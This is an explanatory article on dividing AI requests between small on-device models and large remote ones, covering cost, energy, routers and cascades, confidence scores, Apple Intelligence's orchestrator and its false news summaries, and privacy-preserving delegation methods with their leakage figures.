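# Routing tasks between small local models and large remote ones: the safety consequences

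## How requests are divided between small and large models

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Larger models generally answer better but cost more to run, so many AI products keep models of several sizes and choose one for each request. Each level of such a system is called a tier. *ConsRoute* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical three-tier system: a model of fewer than 4 billion parameters on the user's own device, one of 7 to 30 billion on a nearby server, and one above 30 billion in a data centre. Other systems have two tiers, and some run every tier in the data centre.

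Dividing requests between a small local model and a large remote one saves money and can keep private data on the device. It can also fail in a way that a single-model system cannot. Sending a request to the larger model is called escalation, and a missed escalation occurs when the small model keeps a request and gets it wrong, but the large model would have got it right. The safety of the design depends largely on how often missed escalations happen and whom they affect.

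### Why keep a small model at all

The plainest reason to divide requests between small and large models is price. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list in late 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of that. At the discounted Flex rate, GPT-6 Astra costs a hundred times as much as GPT-6 Luna, so a million requests, each with 1,000 tokens read and 500 written, cost $17,500 on Astra and $175 on Luna. All of these models run on servers, so price is reason enough to divide requests even when none of the models is local.

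Running a model on the user's device eliminates the developer's cost per request. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a word game called Palabrita, estimates that three hints per puzzle for 100,000 daily players would cost hundreds of dollars a day even with a budget cloud model, and nothing per hint on the phone. But local requests drain the user's battery. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. They measured about 50 joules for one summary by a half-billion-parameter model, and often more than 300 for one by a 9-billion-parameter model. A Pixel 8 battery holds roughly 64,000 joules, so about two hundred summaries at 300 joules each would empty it. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) found that two phones were on average three times less energy-efficient than a server handling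 many requests at once, although a server handling one request at a time was less efficient than the phones.

Memory sets a harder limit. At 16 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs over 14 gigabytes, more than most flagship phones have free for an app. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, shrinks the model but makes it somewhat less accurate. Ehsani and colleagues got all eight of their models to run at about 4 bits, but judged only those up to roughly 3 billion parameters quick enough for conversation. The models with 8 and 9 billion parameters took well over ten seconds to give an answer of at most 100 tokens. That judgement may be a little severe, because a phone that shows words as it produces them can be slow and still stay ahead of the reader. *EnerInfer* (2026) cites a reading speed of about 4.8 tokens a second. Users would still have to wait for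 the first word, and the phone would still heat up. *EnerInfer* gives 42°C as the limit for the back of a phone.

Remote models also have delays. In a *SWARM-LLM* (2026) test that sent all 50 questions to the cloud, responses took 4.47 seconds on average, and the slowest 5% took more than 11 seconds. Part of the delay comes from the network, and *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this part varies from moment to moment. A local model needs no connection, which the Android Developers Blog (2025) lists among the benefits of Google's on-device tools.

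Privacy also affects which requests can go to a large remote model. *lm-Meter* (2025) names health care, finance and companies' confidential work as the fields where exposure is most serious. The law still allows some of this data to be processed remotely. US hospitals and insurers may process patient data in a cloud service if they sign a contract binding the provider to the health-privacy rules, according to the law firm Hunton's summary of official guidance. *How to Deploy Generative AI*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, advises but does not require organisations to favour local, secure and specialised systems. An organisation can nevertheless choose to keep certain data on the device, but requests containing that data then cannot be escalated to the large model. If that data includes health questions, for example, the user gets only the small model's answer, even when it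 is doubtful.

### Fixed assignment, routers, cascades and split tasks

The simplest method is fixed assignment, in which a developer decides in advance to send, for example, proofreading to the small model and report-writing to the large one. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, also divides work between the user's device and Apple's servers.

Google's *Hybrid inference* describes four settings for Android developers: device only, cloud only, device preferred and cloud preferred. Under "device preferred", the system uses the cloud only when the local model is unavailable or does not support that type of request. It does not consider difficulty, so a request that the local model processes badly stays on the device. The choice of setting also affects privacy, because only "device only" guarantees that the text stays on the device. Google's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences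 in Android apps* specifies that this setting returns an error when the local model is unavailable. Under "cloud preferred", a user who loses the connection gets the small model instead, and any other failure produces an error. Each response carries a label showing whether it came from the device or the cloud, but the app's designer decides whether users see it.

Developers can also write their own rules, and Google suggests network delay, battery level and the complexity of the request as inputs. Guégain and Coignion recommend using an accurate model while the phone is charging and one that uses less energy as the battery drains. This saves power, but it also means that whether a question is answered correctly may depend on the battery level.

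A router reads a request and picks a model before either model answers. Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) built an early one in *Hybrid LLM*. They collected answers from a small and a large model to the same requests, scored both with an automatic measure of text quality, and trained a small classifier to predict the probability that the small model's answer would be at least as good. The router sent a request to the small model when this probability was above a chosen threshold. With Llama-2 (13 billion parameters) as the small model and GPT-3.5-turbo as the large one, it sent 22% of requests to the small model and lost less than 1% in average quality. They call a request "easy" if the small model roughly matches the large one on it, even if both answer badly.

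In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the request goes on to a larger model if that answer looks doubtful. A cascade can therefore use evidence that a router lacks. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) lists the probabilities that the small model assigned to its own words and the verdict of a separate checking program. However, the user has to wait for the small model to finish before the large one begins. Qiao and colleagues object to this delay, and add that some cascades rely on the small model's confidence without correcting for overconfidence. Many products combine routers with cascades.

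Two models can also share one task. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the device prepares the text and does part of the work of predicting each word, while the server runs the rest of the computation. Both tiers work on the request, so the system doesn't have to choose between them. Other designs let a local model call a remote one for help with part of a task.

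### What a confidence score can and cannot tell

A cascade needs some sign that the small model has failed, usually a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The designer sets a threshold, and the system escalates every request whose score falls below it. Coverage is the share of requests that the small model answers itself, and risk is the error rate among those requests. If correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, raising the threshold lowers both. Researchers also train the rule for handing requests to another model or to a person, an approach called learning to defer.

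Scores can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely they match actual rates of correctness: of all answers with a score of 0.7, about 70% should be right. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well the scores sort. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

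AUROC = Pr(score of right > score of wrong) + ½ Pr(score of right = score of wrong)

A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Suppose a small model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and assigns each a score of 0.7. The scores are perfectly calibrated because their average equals the share of right answers. But all 21 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 10.5 / 21 = 0.5. No threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If the threshold is 0.7 or lower, the small model keeps all ten, with coverage of 100% and risk of 30%. If it is higher, all ten go to the large model. Escalating five at random would leave an average risk of 30% among the five that stay.

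If the scores were changed to 0.95 for the seven right answers and 0.85 for the three wrong ones, calibration would be poor, because the average score would be 0.92 for a model that is right 70% of the time. But escalating every answer that scores below 0.9 would catch all three errors, with 70% coverage and zero risk, so these scores would be far more useful than the original ones for deciding what to escalate.

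Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that real models have a milder form of the same problem. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC for factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above. A cascade would escalate the answers that the simulated model withholds, so at an AUROC of 0.71 it would send about half of the small model's correct answers to the large model unnecessarily. The simulation covers only models without search tools, but it gives a fair idea of what a threshold can achieve at present.

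A model that is well calibrated overall can also be badly calibrated on some kinds of request. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited models that sort short requests into fixed categories. One of them, working in Portuguese, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.045 over all requests and 0.312 over those about dates and times. The paper acknowledges that small groups inflate this measure, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. A single threshold based on the overall figures would suit most requests but not those about dates and times.

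### A thousand requests

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 requests, 100 are hard. The small model gets 95% of the easy ones right and 40% of the hard ones. The large model gets 98% of the easy ones right and 80% of the hard ones. The budget lets the system escalate one request in ten.

If the small model answered every request, it would make 45 errors on the 900 easy requests and 60 on the 100 hard ones, for a total of 105. If the system sends exactly the hard requests to the large model, the small model still makes 45 errors on the easy requests and the large model makes 20 on the hard ones, for a total of 65. If the system instead sends 100 requests chosen at random, the large model receives 90 easy requests and 10 hard ones on average. It makes 1.8 errors on the easy requests and 2 on the hard ones. The small model makes 40.5 errors on the remaining 810 easy requests and 54 on the remaining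 90 hard ones, which brings the total to 98.3.

| Who answers | Errors on easy requests | Errors on hard requests | All errors | Overall accuracy | Error rate on hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 45 | 60 | 105 | 89.5% | 60% |
| Large model for 100 random requests | 42.3 | 56 | 98.3 | 90.2% | 56% |
| Large model for the 100 hard requests | 45 | 20 | 65 | 93.5% | 20% |
| Large model only | 18 | 20 | 38 | 96.2% | 20% |

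Overall accuracy is about three points lower with random escalation than with exact escalation, a gap that a product team might well accept for a simpler system. On the hard requests, however, the error rate is 56% with random escalation and 20% with exact escalation.

A router that escalates exactly the hard requests still wastes part of the budget. These figures assume that the large model gets right everything that the small model does. Of the 100 escalations, 40 are needless because the small model would also have been right, and another 20 achieve nothing because both models fail. The router also leaves 27 missed escalations, which are easy requests that only the large model would have answered correctly. Random choice does much worse, with about 60 missed escalations and about 90 needless ones. An oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly,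 would escalate just 67 requests and finish with 38 errors, as few as the large model makes alone. Detecting difficulty therefore helps, but a router mainly needs to predict how the two models' results will differ on the same request.

### When an error becomes a safety matter

Errors vary in harm, which a simple count ignores. A wrong answer about whether two medicines mix may do far more harm than a clumsy rewrite of an email, which wastes a minute. If each error on a hard request does ten times the harm of an error on an easy one, exact escalation in the example above produces 245 units of harm and random escalation about 602. The ratio rises from about 1.5, when every error counts the same, to about 2.5. Hard requests are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A short, easy-looking question can carry a large risk, and a router that selects requests only by difficulty will leave it with the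 small model.

The consequences of a small model's error also depend on whether anyone notices it. A user who asked for a rewrite can compare it with the original, but a user who asked a factual question usually didn't know the answer and has little to check it against. The system relies on the confidence score to detect errors, and some wrong answers receive high scores. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, one model made 6 errors among the 819 Portuguese answers that it gave with a confidence of 0.97 or more. That error rate is low, under 1%, but a threshold low enough for the small model to handle many requests would accept all six wrong answers.

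Finally, errors may fall on the same people or tasks each time. Suppose the thousand requests come from a hundred people, ten each, and ten of those people send all the hard ones. Random escalation would give every request an equal chance of reaching the large model, but those ten people would each get five or six wrong answers out of ten, while the other ninety would get about one wrong answer for every two people.

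## Apple Intelligence: dividing work between the phone and the server

Apple Intelligence has combined a small model on the device with a larger one on servers since 2024. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced a new generation of it, including Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant that can search a user's messages and photos, answer questions from the web and act inside apps. The assistant now handles requests ranging from setting a timer to drafting an email from old notes, so the system must choose between the device and the servers for each request.

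### Two models on the device, three on servers

Apple's overview describes a family of five models. AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model.

| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Device | 3 billion | Text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Devices with more memory | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | Expressive voices, dictation |
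| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Not given | General server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | Not given | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia processors in Google's cloud | Not given | Complex reasoning, tasks that use tools |

Apple built the models in collaboration with Google. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, told reporters that Apple refined the first four models with outputs from Google's Gemini models. He also said that Cloud Pro is similar in quality to the Gemini models.

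Limited memory keeps most phones to models of a few billion parameters. Core Advanced avoids this limit by keeping all 20 billion of its parameters in flash storage, where the phone also keeps apps and photos, and copying only some of them into working memory. A small block of the model reads the prompt and selects a set of "experts", groups of parameters suited to that input. Other models of this kind select experts again for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that, so Core Advanced updates its selection only periodically as it writes. Apple also sets the number of active parameters in advance for each use, and it tested both dictation and voices with 1 billion. Each answer therefore takes less computation than the total of 20 billion suggests.

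### What decides the tier

Apple fixes much of the division in advance. Image generation always runs on a server, and the more accurate dictation runs on the device. In Shortcuts, Apple's automation app, users can choose the AFM 3 Cloud and Cloud Pro models for their own automations.

The device's memory also limits which model can handle a request. Core Advanced runs on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, and recent iPads and Macs with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. The standard iPhone 17 has 8 gigabytes and doesn't qualify, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026) points out. On such devices, many features run only on servers and respond more slowly, and others seem to be missing. *Proposing Expressive Siri Offload via Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for 8GB Devices*, a post on Apple's developer forum, asks the company to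 run the expressive voices on its servers for these phones, because the first test version of iOS 27 hid or disabled the voice settings. The post argues that the restriction hurts people who rely on the voices and on dictation for accessibility. The same request can therefore reach different models on two phones, and the cheaper phone may well send it to the larger model.

A program called the system orchestrator selects a model on the device or in the cloud when the feature and the hardware allow either. MacRumors reports that the selection depends on the complexity of the request and the personal context it requires, meaning information from sources such as the user's messages, emails and photos. The index that finds this information works entirely on the device. As described, the orchestrator is a router, and Apple mentions no later check on the quality of the small model's answer.

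Apple sends hard requests to Private Cloud Compute, a server system designed to be almost as private as the phone. Google's "device only" setting instead keeps such requests on the phone, and other systems rewrite private text before sending it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the requirements for its servers. A server must not keep the data after processing a request. Nobody, including Apple's own staff, may have special access to a running server, and an attacker must not be able to single out one user's requests. Technical measures must enforce all this, and Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can check it.

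Cloud Pro extends this arrangement to another company's data centres. Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. A permanent ledger records every piece of Google hardware in the system. However, Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* describes this as the one part that users have to take on trust, since the set-up is new and may have vulnerabilities that Apple hasn't found. If the protections hold, privacy is a weak reason to keep a hard request on the phone, and the orchestrator can escalate more freely than one backed by an ordinary cloud service.

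### What Apple has left out

Neither the overview nor the executives' briefing defines "complexity," the crucial word in Apple's account. Neither gives a threshold, the share of requests that stay on the device, or an error rate for the orchestrator.

Estimating the number of missed escalations requires results from the phone and the server on the same requests, and the overview has none. Its published quality results compare new models with older ones in the same tier. Apple's human graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. For AFM 3 Cloud, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly 10% over AFM 3 Cloud, but both run on servers.

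Apple's account of safety describes extra training in several languages, separate guardrail models for particular languages, and attempts by human testers, refined by native speakers, to provoke bad outputs. It reports "significant progress" but gives no rate of harmful outputs for any of the five models, so a reader can't tell whether a harmful request is more likely to succeed on the phone than on the server. Apple planned to publish further evaluations in a technical report later in the summer of 2026.

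### Daily limits

Apple's plans to ration its server models are the clearest public evidence of which tasks it sends to the server. The second test version of iOS 27.3, released on 16 November 2026, gives each device a free daily allowance for features that run on servers. Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) reports that paid iCloud+ plans raise this allowance by a factor of two to twenty.

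Apple calls the allowance generous without giving a number. Chawake (2026), in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%*, reports leaked figures that put it at 20 requests a day, down from 320. The limit may be stricter than that. According to Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026), the 20 are units of allowance, which the leaker calls tokens, and a single request can use two. Someone who made only two-token requests would run out after ten.

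Viticci's *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027* quotes an Apple support page that separates "everyday" requests from "advanced" ones. Texting Mark that a party is at 123 Main Street is an everyday request, while texting him the address of the party and the time to leave home is an advanced one. The user supplies the address in the first request, but in the second the assistant has to find it and then work out a journey. Because the two requests look similar, a router that judged by length or topic would easily confuse them.

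When the allowance runs out, Siri AI notifies the user and pauses advanced requests until the limit resets or the user pays for more. Everyday requests still work. This is safer than falling back on the small model, as Google's "cloud preferred" setting does, because users know when they get no answer and can look up the address themselves.

However, the pause protects only requests that the system classifies as advanced. If it misclassifies one as an everyday request, the small model may answer it whether or not any allowance remains. The limits also give users a reason to simplify their requests late in the day, and make it visible that each escalation uses up some of the allowance. An earlier version of Apple's support page said that limits might vary with the complexity of the request and the demand on the system. If so, the same question could be answered when demand is low but paused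 when it is high.

### How delay enters the decision

Apple's descriptions don't explain how the orchestrator weighs speed against quality. Bao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Quality-Latency Aware Routing for LLM Inference in Wireless Edge-Device Networks*, published a formula for a similar arrangement. They simulated a phone with a 3-billion-parameter model and a nearby server with a 32-billion-parameter one, connected by a fast wireless link. A small classifier reads each request and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how much it needs the large model. The router then adjusts the score for delay:

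adjusted score = score − α × (server time − phone time)

Times are in seconds, and α sets how much each second counts. The request goes to the server if the adjusted score is above a threshold.

The study assumes that the phone takes 0.04 seconds per token and the server 0.02, with a fixed network delay of 0.02 seconds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model's answers averaged 136 tokens and the large model's 460. For a problem of 45 tokens, a length chosen here for illustration, the formula gives these times:

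| Seconds spent on | Phone | Server | Server, if its answers were as short as the phone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the problem | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Network | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Writing the answer | 5.45 | 9.20 | 2.73 |
| Total | 7.25 | 10.12 | 3.65 |

The server generates text twice as fast as the phone but finishes almost three seconds later because its answers are more than three times as long. The network hardly affects the delay. With the study's α of 0.05 for these problems, the delay lowers the score by about 0.14, so a problem that scored 0.60 drops to 0.46 and stays on the phone if the threshold is 0.5. If the large model's answers were as short as the small one's, the score would rise to 0.78 and the problem would go to the server. A developer who wants more escalations could start by shortening the large model's answers.

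A poor connection can change which model answers. Suppose a problem scores 0.70. On the fast link, its adjusted score is 0.56 and it goes to the server. Three more seconds of network delay lower the adjusted score to 0.41, so the small model handles it, even though the problem is just as hard. The user may not know that a weak signal caused the switch.

In the simulation, the method saved some time. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the small model alone got 66% right and the large one 85%. To reach 76%, the router sent 35% of questions to the server and took 70.8 seconds on average. A version with random scores in place of the classifier's had to send 54% and took 75.0 seconds. On the mathematics problems, the advantage shrank as the accuracy target rose, and eventually reversed, because the classifier was little better than chance at picking out the hardest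 problems and subtracting the calculated delay from its difficulty estimates did not correct them.

The MMLU figures also need some caution. With the published average answer lengths and the study's α of 0.03, the delay penalty for a short question is about 1.2, more than the score's entire range. Nearly every question would then stay on the phone, but the router escalated 35% of them, so the simulation must have treated delay differently than the formula implies.

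When a conversation moves to a different model, that model has to read everything said so far. By the study's figures, 400 tokens of history would take the server 8 extra seconds, which at an α of 0.05 adds a further penalty of 0.40. A worrying question late in a long chat with the local model would therefore need a far higher score to reach the server than the same question asked at the start. The effect should be smaller in practice, since the study assumes that reading a token takes as long as writing one, whereas real models read many tokens at once. Taking the history into account let the router send 11% of turns to the server instead of 22% and cut the average delay from 12.2 to 11.2 seconds, at the same quality score. These measures are averages, so a few serious questions that stayed on the phone would barely affect them.

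### False news summaries

Apple Intelligence's best-known failure was in notification summaries, a feature where no router chose between models. The feature condenses several alerts from one app into a line or two on the lock screen. In November 2024, a summary of New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had actually reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In December, a summary of BBC alerts stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported it. The same summary described news from Syria and South Korea correctly, which must have made the false part more believable.

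The BBC complained to Apple, and the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders called on the company to withdraw the feature. More errors followed in January 2025. One summary said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final. Another said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the BBC's story was about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

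Apple first promised an update to make clearer which text its software had summarised. Later in January it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of iOS 18.3. It also put the remaining summaries in italics to set them apart from ordinary alerts. News summaries came back in iOS 26 as an option, with a warning that they might change the meaning of a headline.

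*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple's 2024 report, introduces a model of about 3 billion parameters for the device and a larger one for Private Cloud Compute. The device model handled notification summaries, and Apple described no route for sending a doubtful summary on to the server. Apple also published no test of the server model on the same alerts, so the errors can't be called missed escalations in the strict sense. The larger model might also have reported an arrest warrant as an arrest, but the design included no way to check.

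The phone held the original alerts, so a second program could have compared each summary with them and shown the alerts instead where the two disagreed. This check would have needed no server. It would have used some battery power and caught some errors, though probably not all, since a checking model can also misread a headline.

### What the provider cannot see

A model on the phone keeps messages private, works offline, and leaves no server log for a hacker to steal or a government to demand. But the provider doesn't see what the model writes. Apple heard about the false news summaries because readers shared screenshots and a large broadcaster complained. If a summary had garbled a message from someone's sister about a hospital appointment, only the two of them could have noticed, and they might have blamed each other instead of the model.

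With most products, sending a request from the device to a server at least lets the provider see it. The provider can then keep records, look for recurring errors, and spot an account that drafts hundreds of fraudulent messages. Apple has given up much of this oversight even on its servers. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Craig Federighi, the company's software chief, as saying of users' requests, "They're never accessible to anyone". If that is true, a request sent to Private Cloud Compute gets a stronger model but no more oversight than one that stays on the phone.

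Apple also tests models before release and invites feedback from users, which can reveal failures. Code in an October 2026 test version of tvOS, the Apple TV's software, includes a setting that allows Apple "to collect and use your text and audio interactions" with Siri, dictation and translation, according to MacRumors. The setting's stated purpose is to improve the foundation models, but Apple ruled out training them on user interactions in its June overview, so it may intend to use the material only for testing. Requests from people who opt in can reveal common errors, but they are much less likely to reveal misuse because fraudsters have a strong reason to leave the setting off.

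How much Apple loses by not monitoring the phone depends on the task. When Siri sets the wrong timer, the user can see and correct the mistake, so Apple loses little. A 3-billion-parameter model is also less useful to a fraudster than a large one, which weakens the case for monitoring everyone's phone to catch a few fraudsters. The lack of monitoring matters most for summaries, because people read them instead of the original, and both the user and Apple can miss an error.

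## Private delegation: a local model that asks a remote one for help

Ordinary cloud services lack the protections of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, so researchers have tried having the local model keep the private text and ask the remote model for help with only part of the task. The designer then has to decide which words may leave the device, as well as when to call the remote model.

### Rewriting the request

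*PAPILLON* (Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which a local model rewrites the user's request without the personal details and sends the new version to a remote model. The local model then combines the remote model's answer with the original request to write the reply. In one example, a user wants an email applying for a job as a processor in operations at Wipro in Noida. The local model asks the remote one for a formal email to the human resources department of an unnamed company, and can put the company and city back in afterwards.

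To test the system, the team built PUPA, a set of 901 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. The requests involve job and visa applications, business and financial matters, and quoted emails, and each contains about three private details. The team used part of the set to refine the local model's instructions automatically, then tested the result on a separate 237 requests. Quality is the share of replies that a judging model rated at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 reply. Leakage is the average share of private details that appeared in the request sent to the remote model.

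| System | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON with Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, private details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| PAPILLON with Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 60.9% | 24.9% |
| PAPILLON with Llama-3.2 (1 billion) | 58.0% | 39.3% |

Blanking out the private details before contacting the remote model gave worse replies than using the local model alone. PAPILLON did better than the local model alone, but its four-point gain amounts to nine or ten requests out of 237. The model that judged the replies also agreed with human raters only 65 to 71% of the time, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established.

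The bottom rows matter most for phones, where larger models are usually too slow. The local model with 3 billion parameters let a quarter of the private details through and still produced much weaker replies. The larger local model could also lose the point of a request. When asked to rewrite an email, it once sent the remote model a question about cheap transport. All the "local" models ran on a data-centre processor, so the experiment doesn't measure speed on a real device.

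Later work confirms how much depends on the local model. *PrivScope* (2026) compared five of them and found that using instructions alone to clean a request was brittle, because the result varied with each model's writing style. On PUPA, *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) found that instructions putting privacy first scored best on both measures with Qwen3.5-9B, while a rival set did better with GPT-4.1 Mini. A developer who replaces the local model therefore needs to test for leaks again.

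### Leaving long documents on the device

A short request may depend on hundreds of pages, which are expensive to send to a remote model. In *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), the local model reads them instead. In the simpler version, called Minion, the remote model gets only the question, and the two models exchange messages until the remote one gives an answer.

In the second version, MinionS, the remote model writes a short program without seeing the document. The program cuts the document into pieces and attaches a simple instruction to each, such as finding the total revenue for 2015. The device runs the program, and the local model works through the pieces in parallel. For each piece, it either abstains or returns an answer with an explanation and a citation. The device discards the abstentions and sends the rest to the remote model, which answers the question or requests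 another round.

The team tested both versions on financial reports, patients' records and scientific papers, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the local model and GPT-4o as the remote one.

| System | Accuracy | Share of GPT-4o's accuracy | Remote cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads everything | 72.4% | 100% | $0.233 |
| MinionS | 70.9% | 97.9% | $0.042 |
| Minion | 63.0% | 87.0% | $0.008 |
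| Local model alone | 44.4% | 61.3% | $0 |

Minion cut the remote cost by a factor of about 30 and MinionS by a factor of 5.7, not counting the device's hardware and electricity. MinionS keeps more of the accuracy because small models perform poorly on long texts and multi-part instructions. In a side test with a 3-billion-parameter model, splitting such instructions into separate requests raised performance by 56 points.

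The design can fail in a way that resembles a missed escalation. If the local model abstains on the page that holds the decisive figure, the remote model never receives that page and has little chance of detecting the omission. This can't have reduced accuracy much on the patients' records, where MinionS scored 74.0% and GPT-4o 74.8%.

As Narayan and colleagues acknowledge, neither version is a privacy system. The answers and citations that leave the device may contain passages from a patient's record, and no step removes names. Accuracy also improved when more text left the device. Cutting documents into 5-page pieces instead of 100-page pieces raised accuracy by 11.7 points, but the remote model had to read 2.4 times as many tokens. Narayan and colleagues suggest combining the method with privacy techniques, which would presumably undo some of that gain.

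### Consulting the cloud word by word

The local model can also get help in the middle of a sentence. *Token Level Routing Inference System for Edge Devices* (She, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that pairs a half-billion-parameter model on an M1 MacBook with a 32-billion-parameter model on a server. Before each token, a small classifier on the laptop computes a confidence score from the small model's internal state. If the score is below a threshold, the large model supplies the token. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the small model alone got about half the questions right. Sending under 7% of tokens to the server raised accuracy by 60% in relative terms, to roughly 80%.

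The 7% figure can understate how much of an answer is exposed, because the large model needs the preceding text to choose the next word. The published message format contains the text so far, the small model's internal states and a record of earlier routing decisions. One consultation late in an answer can therefore expose nearly all of it, yet the paper recommends the approach for medical data. Consultations also slow down answers. In a timing test with answers of about 100 tokens, the recommended thresholds of 0.7 to 0.8 led to between 14 and 65 consultations, and the time per answer rose from 28 seconds to between 40 and 86.

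Other designs withhold the private passage and show the cloud model only a public question and the words chosen so far. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, tested whether this protects the passage. On medical questions, 43.0% of the key private tokens were among the 100 tokens that the cloud model ranked most likely to come next at each step. The chosen words reveal private details. For example, an answer that moves towards an opioid antidote suggests that the patient is hardly breathing. The cloud model could have guessed some of the tokens from the question alone, so the figure overstates what the device revealed. Still, the team's defence, which steers the device towards less revealing words, lowered it only to 40.4%. The defence can hide little because the device has to share every word it chooses.

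### A medical question with identifying details

*Privacy-R1* (Hui, Dong et al., 2025) gives an example of a message that mixes useful and identifying details, made by having a model add invented details to an anonymised medical dialogue. The user writes that their mother, Carol, is 68 and flew from Orlando to Philadelphia two weeks ago, and gives the date and flight number. She has had a fever and night chills for five days. A flu test at a named clinic was negative, and her lung X-rays were clear. The user asks whether it could be coronavirus, and adds that she has no insurance.

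To assess the illness, the remote model needs Carol's age, her symptoms, the test results and roughly when she travelled, but not her name, the flight number or the clinic. It's harder to decide whether to send the remark about insurance. It has no bearing on the diagnosis, but without it the remote model may recommend care she can't afford.

In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) turn this reasoning into a rule that a detail should leave the device only if the task requires it. For example, a peanut allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in one for a program that renames files. They tested the rule on medical exam questions to which GPT-4o had added irrelevant personal disclosures. The table shows how many questions each system answered correctly. GPT-4o, given the full text, answered 79.5% correctly.

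| Local model | Alone | With PAPILLON | With a rewriter trained on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 34.0% | 35.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 47.3% | 59.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 60.7% | 49.2% | 66.7% |

With Llama, asking a stronger model for help through PAPILLON lowered the score by 11.5 points compared with using the local model alone. PAPILLON's rewrites kept only 62% of the details needed for the answer, and replies to a different question probably misled the local model. The rewrites also made at least one unnecessary disclosure in 47% of cases.

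Huang and colleagues trained their own rewriter, a 3-billion-parameter model, by penalizing any unneeded disclosure and rewarding it for keeping needed details. It kept 71% of the needed details and leaked an unneeded one in 4.2% of the medical questions. That leak rate comes from matching rewrites against a list of known disclosures. In a separate assessment, a judging model that also looked for revealing combinations of clues found some kind of leak in 68.4% of the rewrites.

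Rewriting can also introduce errors. One question described a child who turned pale and stopped running, and the rewriter added a pet Chihuahua. That addition is harmless, but an invented allergy or medicine could change the advice. Across the systems compared, about 7% of rewrites contained a sensitive detail that the original did not support.

### Clues that remain after the names are gone

Removing Carol's name may not hide her. Suppose 180 people were on her flight, half of them women, and one woman in ninety was 68. Then 180 × ½ × 1/90 = 1, so the flight number, sex and age point to a single passenger. Suppose the rewrite keeps her sex and age but replaces the flight number with a trip from Florida to Pennsylvania that fortnight. If 100,000 people made that trip, in the same proportions, about 556 of them fit the description.

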